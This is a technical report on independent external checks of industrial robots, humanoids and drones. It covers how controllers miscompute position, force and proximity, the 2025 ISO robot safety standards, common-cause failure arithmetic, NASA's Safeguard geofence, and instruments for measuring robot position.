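# Independent physical-state verification for robots: external checks on position, contact force and distance to people

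## What an external check is and why a robot's own account can be wrong

A robot's physical state here means the facts about it that matter for safety, namely its position and speed, the forces it exerts, and its distance to people. The onboard controller consists of the hardware and software that choose and execute the robot's motion, together with the sensors they rely on. It works out the robot's physical state many times a second and acts on the result. An external check measures the same state with a system that does not depend on the onboard controller, such as a camera on a factory ceiling that tracks a robot arm. A second program that reads the arm's own sensors is not an external check, because those sensors are part of the onboard controller.

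The residual is the difference between what the robot reports and what the external check measures. On a healthy industrial arm it is tiny, often a fraction of a millimetre. The external check is still worth its cost because a few ordinary faults leave the robot's reported numbers looking normal, which happens because of how the robot produces them.

### How an arm computes its own state

Take the UR10e, an arm from the Danish manufacturer Universal Robots that many factories use close to people. It has six rotating joints: a base, a shoulder, an elbow and three in the wrist. In each joint an encoder, a sensor that measures rotation, gives the current angle. The controller also holds a geometric model of the arm, which records how long each link is and how each axis is oriented relative to the one before. By applying the six rotations in order, the controller gets the position and orientation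 of the flange, the plate at the end of the arm where the tool bolts on. One more fixed offset, which the installer types in, leads from the flange to the tool centre point, the spot on the tool that does the work. Written as a product of transformations, with q for the joint angles:

T(tool) = T₁(q₁) · T₂(q₂) · … · T₆(q₆) · T(offset)

The controller calculates the tool's position from the six joint angles, a geometric model of the arm and the tool offset, because no sensor in the arm measures it directly. An error in any of these inputs can make the calculated position wrong. The tool's speed can also be wrong, since the controller derives it from the joint speeds and the same geometry.

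Robots report contact force in a similar way. The UR10e has a sensor at the flange that measures force along three directions and torque about three axes. The sensor responds to everything that pulls on the flange, including the tool's weight, so the controller subtracts the weight it expects and treats the remainder as contact. The manufacturer's data sheet, *UR10e technical details* (2020), gives a range of 100 newtons and an accuracy of 5.5 newtons, roughly the weight of half a litre of water. Arms without such a sensor estimate force from motor current, which is roughly proportional to torque. The controller subtracts the torque that its model predicts for gravity, friction and acceleration, and attributes the remainder to contact.

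This kind of arm comes with no sensor for detecting people. The integrator, the firm that installs the robot in a workplace, adds a camera or a lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser light. Mobile robots and humanoids usually have both onboard.

### How each number goes wrong

If a collision or careless repair shifts a joint's zero point by a tenth of a degree, the real arm will be 1.7 millimetres from its computed position at a distance of one metre from that joint. The UR10e's data sheet gives a repeatability of ±0.05 millimetres, about thirty-five times finer, but repeatability measures only how closely the arm returns to the same place. An arm with a constant offset can meet that specification and still be away from its computed position every time. Wear causes a different error by increasing the play between gear teeth. If the encoder is on the motor's side of the gears,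 this play lets the link move a little while the encoder reading stays the same.

A position error of a few millimetres will ruin a weld but rarely hurt anyone. A tool missing from the robot's model is more dangerous. Suppose a technician fits a gripper that reaches 20 centimetres out to the side but leaves the tool offset at the centre of the flange. If the last wrist joint turns at 180 degrees per second, the tip of the gripper moves at about 0.63 metres per second, while the computed speed of the tool centre point is zero because the centre of the flange stays still. Any speed limit that depends on the computed value will not restrict this motion.

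The same omission corrupts the force reading. If the gripper weighs two kilograms and the model leaves it out, the controller counts its weight, about 20 newtons, as contact force. If the arm then presses down on someone's hand with 20 newtons, the hand's upward push cancels the gripper's weight at the flange sensor, and the reported contact force is about zero. Zeroing the sensor with the gripper attached hides the error only until the wrist turns and the weight pulls on the sensor in another direction. A flange sensor also measures only forces applied beyond the flange, so it does not register a person squeezed by the forearm.

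A correct tool position doesn't show how the rest of the arm is moving. A six-joint arm can hold the tip of its tool still and tilt the tool around it. At 90 degrees per second, a wrist 30 centimetres from the tip moves at nearly half a metre per second, and the elbow has to move too. Arms with seven joints can swing the elbow while the tool keeps both its position and its orientation. The robot can therefore correctly report zero speed at the tool centre point while its elbow is moving beside a person. Some arms monitor the elbow as a separate point for this reason. Parts other than the tool have long been a danger. *Robot-related fatality involving a U.S. manufacturing plant employee* (Sanderson, Collins and McGlothlin, 1986) describes the first publicly documented robot-related death in the United States, in which a die-cast operator with 15 years of experience was caught between a safety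 pole and the rear end of a hydraulic robot in July 1984.

A robot's estimate of its distance to people goes wrong mostly when something blocks its view. For example, if an arm with a camera on its wrist picks up a carton 40 centimetres wide and holds it 30 centimetres in front of the lens, the carton blocks a strip two metres wide at a distance of 1.5 metres, which is easily enough to hide a person. The detection software correctly finds nobody in the image. Unless the system was designed to distinguish an area with no people from an area it cannot see, it produces the same output for both, and the controller carries on at full speed.

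A robot's reported speed can also be wrong. The controller has both the speed it commanded and the speed the encoders imply. The two are interchangeable for many purposes, and a status message may carry the commanded one. Suppose the controller ramps the arm down from 1 metre per second to rest over half a second, and the arm follows 50 milliseconds late. For most of the ramp, the arm moves 0.1 metres per second faster than commanded, and it is still moving when the commanded speed reaches zero. A designer can allow for this lag. A slipping brake or a faulty motor drive is a more serious problem, because the arm can move while the commanded speed is zero. The commanded speed is then wrong by the full speed of the arm, at a time when someone needs an accurate figure.

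The distinction matters for speed and separation monitoring, which means keeping a moving robot far enough from people that it can always stop before contact. The required distance depends partly on the robot's speed. *Implementing Speed and Separation Monitoring in Collaborative Robot Workcells* (Marvel and Norcross, 2016), a paper from NIST, the US national measurement laboratory, examines the inputs to the distance equation and assigns the monitoring to external observer systems built into the workcell. But an observer that measures the person's position and copies the robot's speed from a status message is an external check only on the person. If the copied figure is the commanded speed and the robot is actually moving faster, the observer will compute a safe distance that is too short.

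### Safety functions and performance levels

Robot manufacturers build in safety functions rather than relying on the controller alone. A safety function is a protective action of the control system whose failure would immediately raise the risk to someone. An example is stopping the arm when its speed passes a set limit. A safety function always involves a sensor, logic that compares the reading with the limit, and something that acts, usually brakes and a power cut-off.

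Engineers grade the reliability of that chain by performance level, from a to e. The standard ISO 13849-1 defines these levels by the chance of a dangerous failure per hour. Level a allows up to one dangerous failure in 10,000 hours, while level e allows fewer than one in ten million hours. Level d, the usual level for robots, covers rates between one in ten million hours and one in a million hours (about 114 years of continuous running). A separate grade, the category, describes the structure of the chain. In category 3, no single fault may disable the function, which in practice means two channels that check each other. The UR10e's data sheet lists 17 configurable safety functions at performance level d, category 3.

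The performance level covers failures in the safety chain, but not a wrong tool offset fed into a chain that works correctly. If a robot carries a 20-centimetre gripper and both processors are set to "no tool", they will agree with each other and both be wrong about where the tool ends. Assembly's *Robot safety comes of age*, an older trade article, describes the typical arrangement, in which several microprocessors monitor the robot's standard position feedback devices. Duplicate processors and encoders guard against one of them breaking, but they add no new information about where the arm is in the room.

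ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 2* (2025), the current standard for building robots into workplaces, has separate clauses on setting the tool centre point and the payload, and another on verifying the parameters of safety functions. So under the standard, confirming the numbers people type in is a separate task from ensuring that the electronics using them are reliable.

### Which standards apply in late 2026

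Industrial robots fall under ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization revised in 2025 for the first time since 2011. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), covers the robot alone, as an incomplete machine. Part 2 covers the finished application, including the tool, the workpiece, the program and the safeguards around them. Both parts apply to industrial workplaces that the public cannot freely enter, and Part 1 expressly excludes medical, service and consumer robots.

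The revision requires many more explicit safety functions than the 2011 edition. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) counts more than 20 in Part 1, up from just a few, and expects every robot manufacturer to have gaps to close. That includes Universal Robots, which makes the UR10e and employs Nelson Shea as its compliance officer. The US trade association A3 also points to new classes of robot with matching functional-safety requirements and test methods, in a summary included in Automation World's *A3 Updates Industrial Robot Safety Standards*. Nelson Shea expected the 2011 edition to be withdrawn in spring 2027, but ISO's catalogue already listed both its parts as withdrawn by mid-2026.

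The status of ISO/TS 15066 causes even more confusion. This 2016 technical specification set out how people and industrial robots may share a space, and much of the research literature cites it. Most of its requirements are now in Part 2 of ISO 10218, which puts the separation-distance calculation in a binding annex and the contact limits in an informative one. Part 2 also drops the term "collaborative robot", on the grounds that only an application can be collaborative. For example, an arm that may be safe near people on its own can be dangerous when its gripper holds a knife.

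ISO still lists the old specification, *Robots and robotic devices — Collaborative robots* (2016), as published but marks it for revision. Its planned successor, ISO 15066-1, is narrower. *Collaborative Safety*, the project's entry at the German standards body DIN, dates the project's start to June 2025 and gives its subject as biomechanical thresholds and data, meaning how much force and pressure a body can take. A separation check designed today should therefore be based on ISO 10218-2, not the 2016 text.

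Humanoids have no equivalent standard yet. The closest candidate is a draft, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. It covers industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, whether they have two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. It departs from the older standards because cutting the power stops a fixed arm but can make a biped fall on someone nearby. In mid-2026 the draft had only reached committee consultation, several stages before publication. A parallel ISO draft for ordinary industrial mobile robots leaves self-balancing machines to this one.

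A humanoid that serves customers in a shop would come under a different document, ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements for service robots*, a new edition of ISO 13482 in its final approval phase. Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), an AI-written summary of a trade magazine's guide, reported in September that none of the five relevant ISO texts covered in the guide had been published. The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers normally show that they comply with such a law by following a harmonised standard, but there isn't one for walking humanoids.

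China is moving faster, at least in the number of documents. Gasgoo's *Daimon Robotics Participates in Drafting 6 National Standards for Humanoid Robots* (2026) reports that the country's market regulator approved six national humanoid standards in October 2026, including one on environmental perception. Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes an August draft plan for at least 100 key standards by 2028, with safety governance among the areas covered. A study group at the IEEE, the engineers' professional body, has produced a framework for humanoid standards, but according to The Robot Report, the framework identifies gaps and is not itself a standard. As of December 2026, buyers of walking robots have to decide largely alone how much to trust the robot's own sensing.

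### Where the idea came from

The idea of checking a robot externally dates back to at least 1984. *Watchdog Safety Computer Design and Implementation* (Kilmer, McCain and colleagues, June 1984) describes an auxiliary computer that monitored a robot in a machining workstation at what is now NIST. The computer checked the robot's operations during programming, automatic running, debugging and repair to prevent unwanted conditions. The paper separates the safety of personnel from the safety of equipment and addresses only the latter.

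In the late 1980s IBM and the University of California, Davis developed a surgical robot, later sold as ROBODOC, that cut the cavity for a hip implant. Jung's *ROBODOC® System* records its first clinical use in 1990, on dogs at a veterinary hospital in Sacramento, and lists what a surgeon demanded of it. The robot should never run away, it should never push too hard on the patient, the cutter should stay inside a planned envelope, and the surgeon should be in charge at all times. The second and third demands concern physical state (force and position), and the first nearly does. Taylor, Paul and colleagues explain in *Taming the bull* that the robot had redundant checks because it had to move a tool in contact with a patient, so people could not be fenced off from it.

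The design that followed was a full external check. *Image-directed robotic system for precise robotic surgery including redundant consistency checking* (Glassman, Hanson and colleagues, 1992), a patent that IBM filed in May 1990, describes cameras beside the arm that track it and a separate processor that uses their data to halt the motion if the cutter strays. The patent calls this "independent verification" and lists the watchdog paper among its references. Jung's partial list of ROBODOC's safety features includes a second encoder at each joint and a dedicated safety processor, but no cameras. If later versions did drop the cameras, the position check moved back inside the robot, where a second encoder can reveal a failed encoder but not an arm whose base has shifted on the floor.

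### Tests, audits and supervision

Verifying a robot from outside can mean quite different things, and the faults people find depend on which kind of check they use.

An acceptance test is a one-off measurement made before the robot goes into service. An engineer drives the arm to a set of positions and measures them with an outside instrument such as a laser tracker, or has it press on a gauge to measure the force it applies. ISO has published a standard test method for the forces and pressures of contact between robots and people, and Part 2 of ISO 10218 has an annex on validating applications that permit contact. A decent acceptance test will find a gripper missing from the robot's settings, a wrong payload value or a badly zeroed joint. The result holds only for the configuration tested, so a later change of gripper invalidates it.

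Periodic audits repeat such measurements at intervals, or after a collision or repair. They catch faults that develop slowly, such as gearbox wear or a camera mount working loose. But a fault can go unnoticed until the next audit. If audits are three months apart and a fault is equally likely to appear at any time, the average delay is about six weeks. That is usually acceptable for a drift of half a millimetre, but not for a slipping brake.

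Continuous supervision measures the robot the whole time it runs and can intervene. The hip robot's cameras did this for a tool. For people, NIST built a prototype that used laser scanners to measure the position and velocity of anyone or anything moving around a robot, then computed the safe separation from those measurements. Only continuous supervision can catch the person behind the carton or the arm that keeps moving after a stop command, because these faults come and go within seconds. It is also by far the most demanding of the three kinds of check. An instrument at an acceptance test can take a minute over each reading and can be replaced if it breaks. A supervising camera has to produce each measurement in time to stop the arm, on every shift. Once people rely on it to stop the robot, it is part of a safety function and needs its own performance level.

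## Deciding how independent the check must be

A check on a robot can be independent of some faults but not others. Cameras on a factory ceiling don't rely on the arm's encoders, so they will reveal a failed encoder. But if they take the position of the arm's base from the robot's own configuration file, an error in that file will shift both systems' position estimates by the same amount and leave the residual at zero. Designers can find most of these shared dependencies on paper before anyone buys hardware.

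### Listing what the robot and the check share

The first step is to write down the claim that the check has to verify, in a form that a measurement could contradict. "No part of the arm leaves this volume" is specific enough, while "The robot is safe" is too vague. The wording of the specific claim rules out some checks. "No part of the arm" covers the elbow, the gripper and anything the gripper holds, so tracking only the tool is not enough. "This volume" is a region of the room, so the check has to measure positions relative to the room and not just angles between links.

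The next step is to list everything the controller's evidence for the claim depends on, make the same list for the proposed check, and cross out every item that appears on both. Only the items left on the check's list can expose an error in the claim. For an arm like the UR10e, the controller's list includes the six joint encoders, the stored link lengths, the tool offset, the base location, the processor and its clock, the power supply, and the technician who entered the settings.

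Some shared items are harmless. Robot brakes usually clamp when they lose power, so a power cut that disables both the controller and the check also stops the arm. A shared item is dangerous if one fault in it could leave both systems reporting normal operation. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses commercial rocket launches, applies a similar test to the systems that track a rocket in flight. Its *Tracking for Launch and Reentry Safety Analysis* (2022) advises that no single failure in a tracking source should make a malfunctioning rocket look normal. It treats a source as independent if it is electrically, mechanically and structurally separate from the others, so that one does not influence another.

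For a robot, the list should cover at least the sensor, physical principle, coordinate frame, clock, power supply, network, software supplier, operator and path to the brakes.

A check can share a source of error with the robot even if it uses a separate sensor. The FAA's *Support systems* (2012), a section of an earlier edition of the launch rules, requires at least two independent sources of position data, one of them independent of the rocket's guidance system. If the safety crew also use data from the guidance system, it must be validated against another source that is independent of anything that aids the guidance. Similarly, if a warehouse robot corrects its position using reflectors on the walls, a check that uses the same reflectors will repeat the error when someone moves one.

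Two separate sensors can also fail together if they rely on the same physical principle. Low sun through a window can blind two cameras from different manufacturers, and two lidars can both miss a clean glass door. Pairing a camera with a lidar or a radar makes it less likely that the same conditions will cause both sensors to fail.

A check can also depend on the robot through its coordinate frame, which is easier to overlook. Comparing two systems requires registration, which means finding the transformation that puts their measurements in one frame. The quickest method is to drive the arm to several positions and fit the camera's frame to the positions that the robot reports, but the fit absorbs any constant error. If the arm's reported position is always off by 10 millimetres in one direction, the camera's frame will shift by the same amount, and the two systems will agree on the wrong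 position even when the arm is about to hit a wall. Registering the camera against a separate survey of the room avoids this. A good registration can also become inaccurate later. The FAA guidance requires a tracking source to be verified again after a shock such as the separation of a rocket stage, and a collision is a good reason to do the same for a robot.

An error in a shared clock gives both systems the same wrong speed. If both take the time from a controller clock that runs 10 percent fast, each will divide the distance moved by too long an interval and report a speed about 9 percent too low. The check should therefore have its own clock and use it to record when each message arrives.

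A complete loss of power usually stops the arm, but a brief dip in voltage may restart the camera's computer while the arm keeps moving. A separate power supply helps, as does treating a loss of signal from the check as an alarm. A burst of other network traffic can also delay the stop signal. The 2012 launch rule requires at least two complete circuits for each data link, with physically separate routes. In a robot cell, a dedicated wire from the check to the stop circuit is often enough.

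Buying the check from another company doesn't guarantee different software. Two products may use the same library for detecting people, or their learned models may be trained on the same images. In *Towards Safe World Models*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) discuss this problem for world models, which are learned models that predict the consequences of an action. They write that when one model evaluates another system's behaviour, the value of its evidence depends on whether it is sufficiently independent of that system, and they warn that shared representations and data create failures common to both. A buyer should therefore ask suppliers where their detection software and training data came from.

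Even an otherwise independent check can miss an error if the operator enters the same wrong gripper length into both the robot and the check. A second person should measure the gripper without seeing the operator's figure.

A check can have its own sensors, clock and staff and still fail if its alarm reaches the brakes only through the controller, because a frozen controller won't pass the alarm on. The check therefore needs its own switch in the circuit that cuts power and applies the brakes. The launch rule similarly requires that the safety crew's controls be dedicated to the flight safety system and not rely on equipment shared with other systems. Even with separate switches, all checks depend on the same brakes, since an arm usually has only one per joint, so the brakes need a separate test.

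### From a second encoder to an outside party

Common arrangements fall into a rough order of independence.

| Arrangement | What it adds | What it leaves exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Second encoder on each joint | A second reading of each joint angle | Wrong tool offset, shifted base, wrong link lengths, faults in the controller |
| Separate unit mounted on the robot | Its own sensors, processor and power | Shared vibration and impacts, settings from the same operator, views that the robot's body blocks |
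| Sensors that the site owns | Positions measured in the room, on hardware that a fault in the robot is unlikely to damage | Building power and network, blocked views, staff who set up both systems and want production to continue |
| Sensors that a third party runs | Different staff, with no stake in the result | The same blocked views, delay on outside links, the third party's own mistakes |

Site-owned sensors bring the biggest physical gain for a fixed arm because they are the first arrangement in the table that can directly show that the base has moved across the floor. A separate onboard unit might also show this, but only if it measures its position against something in the room.

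Using a third party changes people's incentives but does little to improve the measurement itself. A production manager loses money on every false stop, meaning a stop when no dangerous state exists, and may be tempted to loosen the alarm threshold. An outside firm has less reason to do so if its fee doesn't depend on the robot's uptime. The firm serves as an oracle if the manufacturer, the site owner and the insurer agree in advance to accept its measurements. This is useful after an injury, when the parties may dispute how fast the arm was moving. It doesn't justify routing a stop signal through a distant data centre, because the site can keep its own fast stop and give the outside firm a separate record.

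How far down the table to go depends on the claim being checked. A second encoder may be enough if the only worry is encoder failure. The claim "No part of the arm leaves this volume" needs sensors in the room, or at least a separate unit that independently measures its position relative to the room.

### What a shared cause does to the arithmetic

In *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, Rausand and Lundteigen define common-cause failures as events in which multiple failures occur because of a shared cause. For a robot, the worst such event disables both its own sensing and the check on that sensing.

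Suppose the robot's own speed limit and an external speed check each fail dangerously at a rate λ of one per million hours. A dangerous failure is one in which the channel stops protecting people without any sign. Staff test both channels every T = 24 hours and repair any faults they find. A fraction β = 5 percent of each channel's failures come from a shared cause that disables both.

For the two channels to fail by coincidence, both have to break between the same two tests. Each has a probability of λT, or 2.4 × 10⁻⁵, of failing on a given day. Multiplying the two probabilities and dividing by 24 hours gives the hourly rate:

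coincidence: (λT)² / T = λ²T = (10⁻⁶)² × 24 = 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour

shared cause: βλ = 0.05 × 10⁻⁶ = 5 × 10⁻⁸ per hour

Strictly, the first line should count only the 95 percent of failures that are not shared, which lowers it to about 2.2 × 10⁻¹¹. Either way, both channels are roughly 2,000 times as likely to fail from a shared cause as by coincidence. The expected wait is about 2,300 years of continuous running for a shared cause and nearly five million years for a coincidence.

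So the second channel cuts the danger by a factor of 20, not the roughly 40,000 a designer would expect if they ignored shared causes. More frequent testing barely helps. Hourly tests would reduce the coincidence rate to 10⁻¹² but leave the total at 5 × 10⁻⁸. Even with yearly tests, coincidences would contribute only about 9 × 10⁻⁹, less than a fifth of the shared-cause rate. Reducing β from 5 to 1 percent, which is the aim of striking shared items off the list, makes the pair almost five times safer.

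The 5 percent is an assumption, and possibly an optimistic one. According to Instrumentation Tools, a trade site for process engineers, many plants that follow good engineering practice use a β between 1 and 5 percent, but the figure can be substantially higher at plants that don't. *Common cause failures in safety-instrumented systems*, a study of some 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas facilities, found higher values than many data sources give. Those numbers describe petroleum equipment, so someone pairing cameras with a robot arm should test whether the design is still reliable enough at several values of β.

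The formula also covers only failures that occur at random. If both channels use a wrong gripper length, the error is present from the start, and a daily test that doesn't measure the gripper will not find it.

### NASA's Safeguard

NASA's Langley Research Center worked through most of these choices for small drones. Many drones have a geofence, a software boundary meant to keep them inside a permitted area or out of a forbidden one. In 2016, Dill, Young and Hayhurst pointed out in *SAFEGUARD* that most geofences share the autopilot's processor and position data. A hardware failure can therefore send the drone off course and disable the geofence at the same time.

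Their alternative, Safeguard, is a separate box with its own processor, power and positioning. During flight it takes no inputs from the drone's other systems. It has one output that warns the autopilot and another that ends the flight through a separate mechanism, for example by cutting power to the motors. Optical isolation on the outputs keeps electrical signals from travelling back into the box. Both outputs start in the "violation" state and change only when Safeguard has enough data to show that the drone complies with its limits, so a box that hasn't started properly prevents take-off.

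The design can end a flight by dropping the aircraft because losing an unmanned aircraft is not in itself a safety catastrophe. If the drone comes down inside an area chosen to protect people, the loss is mainly financial.

Safeguard uses three nested boundaries. The hard boundary is the line the drone must never cross. Safeguard continually calculates ε, the furthest the drone could travel after termination, and places the termination boundary that distance inside the hard boundary. The warning boundary lies ρε from the hard boundary, and the operator chooses ρ, which must be greater than 1. If ε is 15 metres and ρ is 1.5, Safeguard warns the autopilot 22.5 metres from the hard boundary and cuts power at 15 metres. Both distances grow with the drone's speed.

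For positioning, the box combines GPS with inertial sensors and an altimeter. GPS signals can fade or bounce near buildings, and jamming can block them, so the design has room for a second source. NASA chose Locata, a commercial system that works independently of GPS, using a network of small radio transmitters on the ground. Within range of the transmitters, this takes the satellites off the list of shared items. Both sources still rely on radio, so they differ less in physical principle than GPS and a camera would.

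The software has to decide whether a point lies inside a polygon. A follow-up paper by Young, Dill and colleagues, also called *SAFEGUARD*, describes two methods that run side by side. Ray casting draws a line outward from the drone and counts the edges it crosses; an odd number means the drone is inside. The winding-number method counts how many times the boundary goes around the drone. NASA specified and verified the algorithms in the Prototype Verification System, a program for building and checking mathematical proofs, and this work exposed awkward shapes that ordinary testing might have missed.

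Dill, Hayhurst and colleagues acknowledge limits to their proofs in *UAS Autonomous Hazard Mitigation through Assured Compliance with Conformance Criteria*. They proved many of the core sub-functions correct for real numbers of infinite precision, but the drone's computer rounds its numbers. They also did not completely prove the ray-casting method as a whole. They therefore ran the code and the mathematical specification on 500 polygons with 200 test points each. Where the two disagreed about a point, they checked that it lay very close to an edge. This is decent evidence that rounding does no practical harm, and more than exists for most robot safety software.

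Young and colleagues then tested Safeguard in flight. In one series, they left it disconnected from the drone's other systems and recorded its signals as the drone flew back and forth across a boundary. They found no false alarms and no missed detections, meaning dangerous states that the check fails to report. In another test, an eight-rotor drone flew along a street at 8 metres per second toward a forbidden intersection. It backed away in response to the warning three times, getting closer to the boundary on the later attempts because it was flying more slowly. The team then simulated an autopilot failure in which the drone ignored the warning and kept going. Safeguard triggered the termination signal, which the team had set to force a landing to avoid damaging the aircraft, and the drone stayed out of the zone.

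In a later campaign, Safeguard actually cut the drone's power. *Safeguard with Autonomous Navigation Demonstration Technical Closeout Report* (Geuther, Glaab and colleagues, 2020) describes 48 flights in preparation for a drone competition. The team connected the termination line to a small explosive cutter that severed the motor cable, bypassing the autopilot completely. They planned two terminations, and the first became a more realistic test than they intended. When the operator switched to automatic flight, the drone surged upward, went into an emergency descent and drifted with the wind toward the boundary. Safeguard cut the power while the safety pilot was still trying to regain control. The drone fell inside the boundary, as did the second one, which flew toward the limit as planned.

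The first drone travelled about 6 metres further during its fall than a simple ballistic calculation predicts. The team calculated that a drone falling from 30 metres while moving at about 4.5 metres per second could drift an extra 8.6 metres in a 15-knot wind, and recommended a 10-metre buffer. The check used its own data and cutter, but its model of the fall still needed correcting based on a real crash.

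These flights also show that a particular installation can be less independent than its design. In the 2020 configuration, both position sources were GPS. The software ended the flight if either source failed or if the two diverged too far. This deals with a broken receiver but may not catch an error that shifts both positions by a similar amount, such as one caused by signals reflecting off a nearby wall. *Testing a Run-Time Assurance Framework Coupled with Integrated Risk Mitigation Capabilities*, by Ancel, Moore and colleagues, describes a later campaign in which another part of the chain became shared. For the first 61 flights, the research equipment had no connection to the autopilot and only logged the manoeuvres it would have commanded. For the next 54, the team connected the two and set up the system to turn a Safeguard alarm into a landing command to the commercial autopilot. Ancel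 and colleagues acknowledge that a full version would need an independent, highly assured controller in case the autopilot could no longer control the aircraft.

The operator is also still a shared dependency. In the 2016 prototype, the operator loaded the boundaries before flight, and Safeguard will enforce a boundary even if it was drawn in the wrong place. To address this, NASA handled the boundary data under the quality standards that airlines use for navigation data.

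Safeguard rides on the drone it monitors, but this report counts it as an external check because it does not depend on the onboard controller. Being outside the robot does not make a check independent, since a ceiling camera that takes its coordinates and clock from the robot still depends on it. Safeguard is independent of the autopilot, but damage to the airframe can disable it. When the first drone hit the ground in 2020, the impact cut Safeguard's power and destroyed the last part of its recording, whereas a tracker on the ground would have kept running.

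### The case against adding channels

Every extra channel costs money and brings new ways to fail. Dill, Young and Hayhurst concede that the redundant systems and certification used for airliners would impose high costs on the drone industry. Under the 2020 rule that ended a flight when either GPS source failed, a fault in one receiver could bring down an otherwise healthy drone. On a factory floor, if each of two checks causes a false stop once every 1,000 hours, the robot will stop falsely about twice as often as with one check. Frustrated workers may then bypass the checks, making the cell less safe than before.

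NASA tries to limit cost by keeping the checker small. Its Safeguard system only decides whether a drone's predicted fall would stay inside a polygon, and leaves flying and route planning to other systems. That task is simple enough to verify thoroughly, and the complicated autopilot costs no more than before. (Engineers call this pairing the Simplex pattern.) The target was a box of about one by two by three inches, weighing eight ounces. The cost argument is plausible, but the 2018 paper described the work to validate the certification costs as still under way. Ceiling sensors that must track a whole robot arm and everyone near it will be harder to keep that simple.

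To limit the harm a faulty checker can do, designers can give it no power except to stop the robot. A broken checker can then waste time by stopping the robot needlessly, but it can't steer the arm into anyone. This works for a fixed arm that can safely stand still, but less well for a walking robot that may fall or a drone above a crowd. In the later NASA flights, the pilot could open a relay to block the research system's commands to the autopilot. This guards against a faulty checker, but it also lets one person switch off the protection.

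The objection is strongest against adding more identical channels. In the simple β calculation, a third identical channel leaves the shared-cause rate at 5 × 10⁻⁸, because the same event disables all three. It can reduce false stops if the channels vote, but it barely reduces the main danger. For the same money, a designer would usually do better to keep two channels and remove something they share, such as having one technician type both gripper lengths.

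## Checking where the robot is

If an arm has to stay inside a marked volume with 50 millimetres to spare, an instrument with an error of 10 millimetres is accurate enough to check it. Detecting that the arm's base has shifted a millimetre across the floor takes a much more accurate instrument. Besides accuracy, a designer has to consider how much of the robot the instrument covers, how often it delivers a reading, and what makes it fail.

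### Five ways to measure position

These are typical figures for good conditions:

| Method | Error | Readings per second | Coverage | Common failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laser tracker | 0.01 to 0.1 mm | Up to about 1,000 | One reflector, across a large room | The robot turns the reflector away |
| Infrared cameras with markers | 0.1 to 2 mm | 100 to several hundred | A few cubic metres, or a hall with enough cameras | A hidden marker or a knocked camera |
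| Fixed laser scanner | 10 to 50 mm | 10 to 50 | One flat slice through the room | Parts of the robot above or below the slice |
| Ordinary cameras without markers | 10 to 20 mm for a whole arm | 20 to 35 | Whatever is in the picture | A person or equipment in front of the arm |
| Ultra-wideband radio | Up to 100 mm | 10 to 100 | A whole building | Bodies, furniture and walls in the signal's path |

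A laser tracker follows a small reflector on the robot with a beam and computes the reflector's position from the beam's direction and length. *A comparative study on the accuracy & repeatability of mobile robotic platforms* (Nabi Pour, Pierce and colleagues, 2026) reports a standard deviation of 7 micrometres in readings of a stationary reflector. The error grows with distance. *A Unified Calibration Framework for High-Accuracy Articulated Robot Kinematics* (Tobuschat, Duenser and colleagues, 2026) gives a specification of 15 micrometres plus 6 micrometres per metre, or 75 micrometres at ten metres.

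However, a reflector only works within about 30 degrees of facing the tracker. When Nabi Pour and colleagues drove mobile robots around a rectangle, the tracker lost the reflector at every corner, and they had to stop the robot and re-aim the reflector by hand. *A quantitative investigation for deployment of mobile collaborative robots in high-value manufacturing* (2024) describes a motorised stage that uses a separate system of 12 infrared cameras to keep the reflector facing the tracker. That is a lot of equipment for tracking one point on one robot, so laser trackers suit acceptance tests and audits better than continuous supervision.

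Infrared cameras locate markers on the robot, which are either reflective balls or small lights. Each camera gives a direction to the marker, and two or more directions fix a point. The result is usually less accurate in depth than sideways. In *Reproducible Optical Tracking Precision*, Krumpek, Kroeger and Mohr (2025) found an error of ±0.12 millimetres across the line of sight and ±0.74 millimetres along it with three cameras mounted side by side. In fast motion, the average error fell from 1.09 millimetres with two cameras to 0.24 with five. They also ran about 40 calibrations, and only a few met their target of 0.2 millimetres, so a data sheet is a poor guide to what a particular installation will achieve. *Techno-Economic analysis for Smart Hangar inspection operations through Sensing and Localisation* (2025) puts the error of commercial systems at about 0.15 millimetres for still objects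 and under 2 millimetres for moving ones, but those figures don't come from large industrial sites.

A fixed laser scanner sweeps a beam around the room and records the distance to whatever the beam hits. If it takes a reading every half degree, neighbouring points are 44 millimetres apart at five metres. Software locates the robot by fitting its known outline to these points. This works reasonably well for a wheeled robot, but an arm can reach over the scanning plane without appearing in the data.

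Ordinary cameras can locate a robot without anything attached to it. *CtRoFlow* (Shao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses a neural network to find an arm's joints in a single colour image and estimate their positions in three dimensions. On four sets of real images of a Franka Panda arm, the average error was between 9 and 19 millimetres. The method doesn't use the robot's joint angles, so a failed encoder can't affect its estimates. Shao and colleagues compared it with DREAM, an older method that does use them. One version of DREAM had an average error of 492 metres on one set of images, presumably because some of its estimates were wildly wrong. A check built on such software has to reject positions that the robot can't physically reach.

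Hao, Huber and colleagues (2026), in *Streamlining stereo differentiable rendering for marker-free real-time tracking of surgical robots*, matched the arm's outline in two camera views to a computer model. They processed about 33 frames per second with an average error of 1.24 centimetres. They took the joint angles from the robot and kept the joints still while they moved the base or the camera, so their method checks where the arm stands but not its joint angles. In the three sequences where an operator's body hid several joints, the average error rose to between 3.6 and 7.5 centimetres, and the worst frame was off by 65 centimetres. This is a serious weakness in a safety check, because the cameras are least reliable when someone is close to the arm. Markerless tracking can be much more accurate at short range. *MarUco* (2026) reports an error of 0.78 millimetres for a small surgical instrument,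 at about 19 readings per second.

Ultra-wideband radio measures how long pulses take to travel between a tag on the robot and fixed anchors. The pulses travel 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so even small timing errors noticeably change the measured distance. According to *Position estimation based on UWB swarm optimization and comparison against traditional trilateration* (2025), the position error can fall below 10 centimetres only with a clear line of sight, and furniture and human bodies add error. The method is accurate enough to show which aisle a warehouse robot is in, but not whether an arm is about to touch a wall.

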